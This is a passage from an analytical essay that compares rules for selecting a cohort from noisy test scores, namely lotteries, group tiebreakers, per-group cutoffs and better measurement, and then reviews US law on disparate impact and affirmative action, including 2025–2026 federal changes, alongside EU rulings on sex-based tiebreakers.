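This kind of objective values people by how much they add to the cohort, rather than aiming to treat equal scores equally. In the example with three candidates, once the first has a place, the one with a quality of 0.5 adds 0.27 to the cohort's value and the one with 0.3 adds 0.55. Kleine Buening, Segal and colleagues (2021), in *On Meritocracy in Optimal Set Selection*, argue that merit in this setting is a person's expected marginal contribution, and show that this measure satisfies a set of fairness axioms. The rejected candidate with 0.5 could object that their merit then depends on who else applied.

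### Lotteries and tiebreakers

The smoother rules use lotteries to satisfy individual fairness. Another argument for lotteries is that scores are uncertain evidence of performance, but a strict ranking treats them as certain. *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) proposes that an applicant's chance of a high rank should reflect the probability that they deserve it. If two people compete for one place and the evidence makes it 60 per cent likely that the first is better, a strict ranking always selects the first, while a fair lottery gives the second a 40 per cent chance. Because the lottery lowers the selector's expected results, a policymaker can require only a fraction of that chance. If the fraction is one-half, the second person must have at least a 20 per cent chance.

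Many selectors prefer to use a lottery only for close decisions. Suppose a selector admits everyone who scores above 1.5, about 58 people, and treats the 82 applicants between 1.0 and 1.5 as equals. If the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.5, luck alone could easily produce gaps of up to 0.5 between their scores. A draw for the remaining 42 places gives each of the 82 a 51 per cent chance of admission.

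This does not increase diversity. B still gets about 9 places, because only 9 of the 82 belong to B. A lottery helps a lower-scoring group only if it extends to lower scores, where more of the group's members are.

The selector could instead use group membership as a tiebreaker, giving places to everyone from B in the band before drawing lots among the rest. B then gets about 13 places, and the chance of selection for members of A in the band falls from 51 to 45 per cent. With a narrower band, from 1.1 to 1.3, B gets about 11. The rule reaches parity only if the selector treats applicants with scores of 0.8 and 1.3 as equally good.

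Like the Finnish hiring rule, the tiebreaker violates individual fairness under a metric based on scores. But using it requires very few assumptions about why the groups differ, because even if the scores are accurate, the people selected by the tiebreaker are about as good as those they displace.

The table compares the rules by the average performance of the cohort. The changes are relative to the cutoff.

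| Rule for 100 places | Places for B | Change if the whole gap is real | Change if the whole gap is error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Lottery between 1.0 and 1.5 | 9 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Tiebreaker for B, then lottery | 13 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Top tenth of each group | 20 | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Square-root objective on raw scores | 26 | −0.07 | +0.02 |
| Smooth rule that ignores groups | 12 | −0.61 | −0.59 |
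| Fair affirmative action with the smooth rule | 20 | −0.64 | −0.58 |

Most of the losses come from randomness rather than from preferring B. If the selector used the tiebreaker but ranked the rest of the band by score, the cohort's average would fall by less than 0.01. Moving from the smooth rule to fair affirmative action lowers it by 0.03 if the gap is real. So a selector who cares only about average performance has little reason to oppose a modest preference and more reason to oppose lotteries. The strongest objection to a preference is that some individuals in A lose places.

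### Better measurement

All of these rules take the scores as given. A selector who learns more about the applicants can partly avoid choosing between the rules, because better information corrects scoring errors without requiring the selector to assume their size in advance.

If the gap between A and B is real, the right cohort is everyone who scores above 1.21. If the gap is all error, it is everyone above 1.28 in A and everyone above 0.78 in B. The doubtful cases are the applicants who score between 0.78 and 1.28, about 94 from A and 13 from B. The selector can accept everyone above that range, reject everyone below it and give these 107 people an accurate interview. If B's scores are 0.5 too low, the selector will learn this from the interviews, and B will get 20 places. If the scores are accurate, B will get 9. The selector gets the right cohort in both cases and treats everyone the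 same way.

Real interviews are less accurate than this, and an interviewer who shares the test's bias would only confirm it. Repeating the test would not help either, because that reduces random error but not bias. The selector needs a different kind of evidence, such as a structured interview or a sample of the applicant's work.

It also helps to spend less effort on applicants whose result is already clear, as Schumann and colleagues' method does. In their simulation, each application received 1.17 assessments on average, and 5 per cent of these assessments were interviews. Screening algorithms that give a bonus for uncertainty, as in "Hiring as Exploration", apply a similar idea.

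Better measurement requires more money and staff time from the institution and extra interviews for applicants. People who benefited from the old errors lose their places, but they have a weak claim to keep them. Better measurement doesn't guarantee a diverse cohort, because more accurate scores reduce group B's share if the gap is real.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 rules out several of these methods for employment tests. It forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cutoffs or otherwise alter results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to public employment offices that converted scores on an aptitude test into ranks within racial groups. The ban covers both taking the top tenth of each group on a test and adding half a point to B's scores. It has no exception for tests that understate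 a group's performance, so an employer who discovers such an error has to change the test for everyone or give it less weight.

Colleges can't use race in these ways either since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision, although they can still compare students within each high school.

Tiebreakers used to have more legal support. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed a California county agency to promote a woman who scored 73 in an interview over a man who scored 75, under a plan to correct an imbalance in its workforce. The federal government has since turned against such plans. In March 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, warned that adding people to a candidate list or leaving them off because of race or sex may be unlawful. That makes a Rooney Rule risky for American employers.

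American law has also long pushed employers in the other direction. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a practice can be illegal if it disproportionately excludes one group, even if the employer did not intend this. The Supreme Court adopted the doctrine in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which concerned a company that required a high school diploma or a pass on an intelligence test, neither of which was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress wrote it into statute in 1991. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity, and the employer can answer that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

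The federal government has been withdrawing from the disparate-impact doctrine since April 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to make its enforcement a low priority (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies*, 2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the doctrine from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. On 9 June 2026, the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to make decisions based on race.

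The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks are job-related, and employers need to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. It also rejects the EEOC's rules on affirmative action and on the studies employers use to validate tests.

The Office of Legal Counsel uses *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) to illustrate the pressure on employers. New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, found that white candidates had done better, and threw out the results for fear of a disparate-impact claim. The Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost such a claim. An employer is therefore safer if it looks for a test with a smaller racial gap before testing anyone.

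The opinion has not abolished disparate-impact liability. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. Private lawsuits and state-law claims remain possible, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026), so an employer who relies on the opinion could still lose in court. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that former EEOC leaders have called the opinion a risk to employers.

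The EEOC rescinded two guidance documents nearly 40 years old on 30 June 2026. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency also sent the White House a proposal, for review, to withdraw its 1978 hiring guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule. In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and type of job (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). Without those reports, outsiders would find it harder to notice a disparity.

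European Union law allows tiebreakers based on sex, within limits that the Court of Justice set in three cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were underrepresented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because employers had to consider each candidate individually and could choose the man if reasons specific to him outweighed the preference for the woman. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could give a university post to a less qualified candidate of the underrepresented sex, but said that a preference between candidates of equal or nearly equal merit could be lawful.

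A 2022 EU directive applies the same idea to the boards of large listed companies. If a company has not met its target for gender balance, it must prefer the candidate of the underrepresented sex when two are equally qualified, except where weighty reasons favour the other. A rejected candidate can ask for the criteria and the comparison the company used. If A were men and B were women, this approach would permit something like the narrow-band tiebreaker, which gives B about 11 places, but not taking the top tenth of each group if the scores were accurate.
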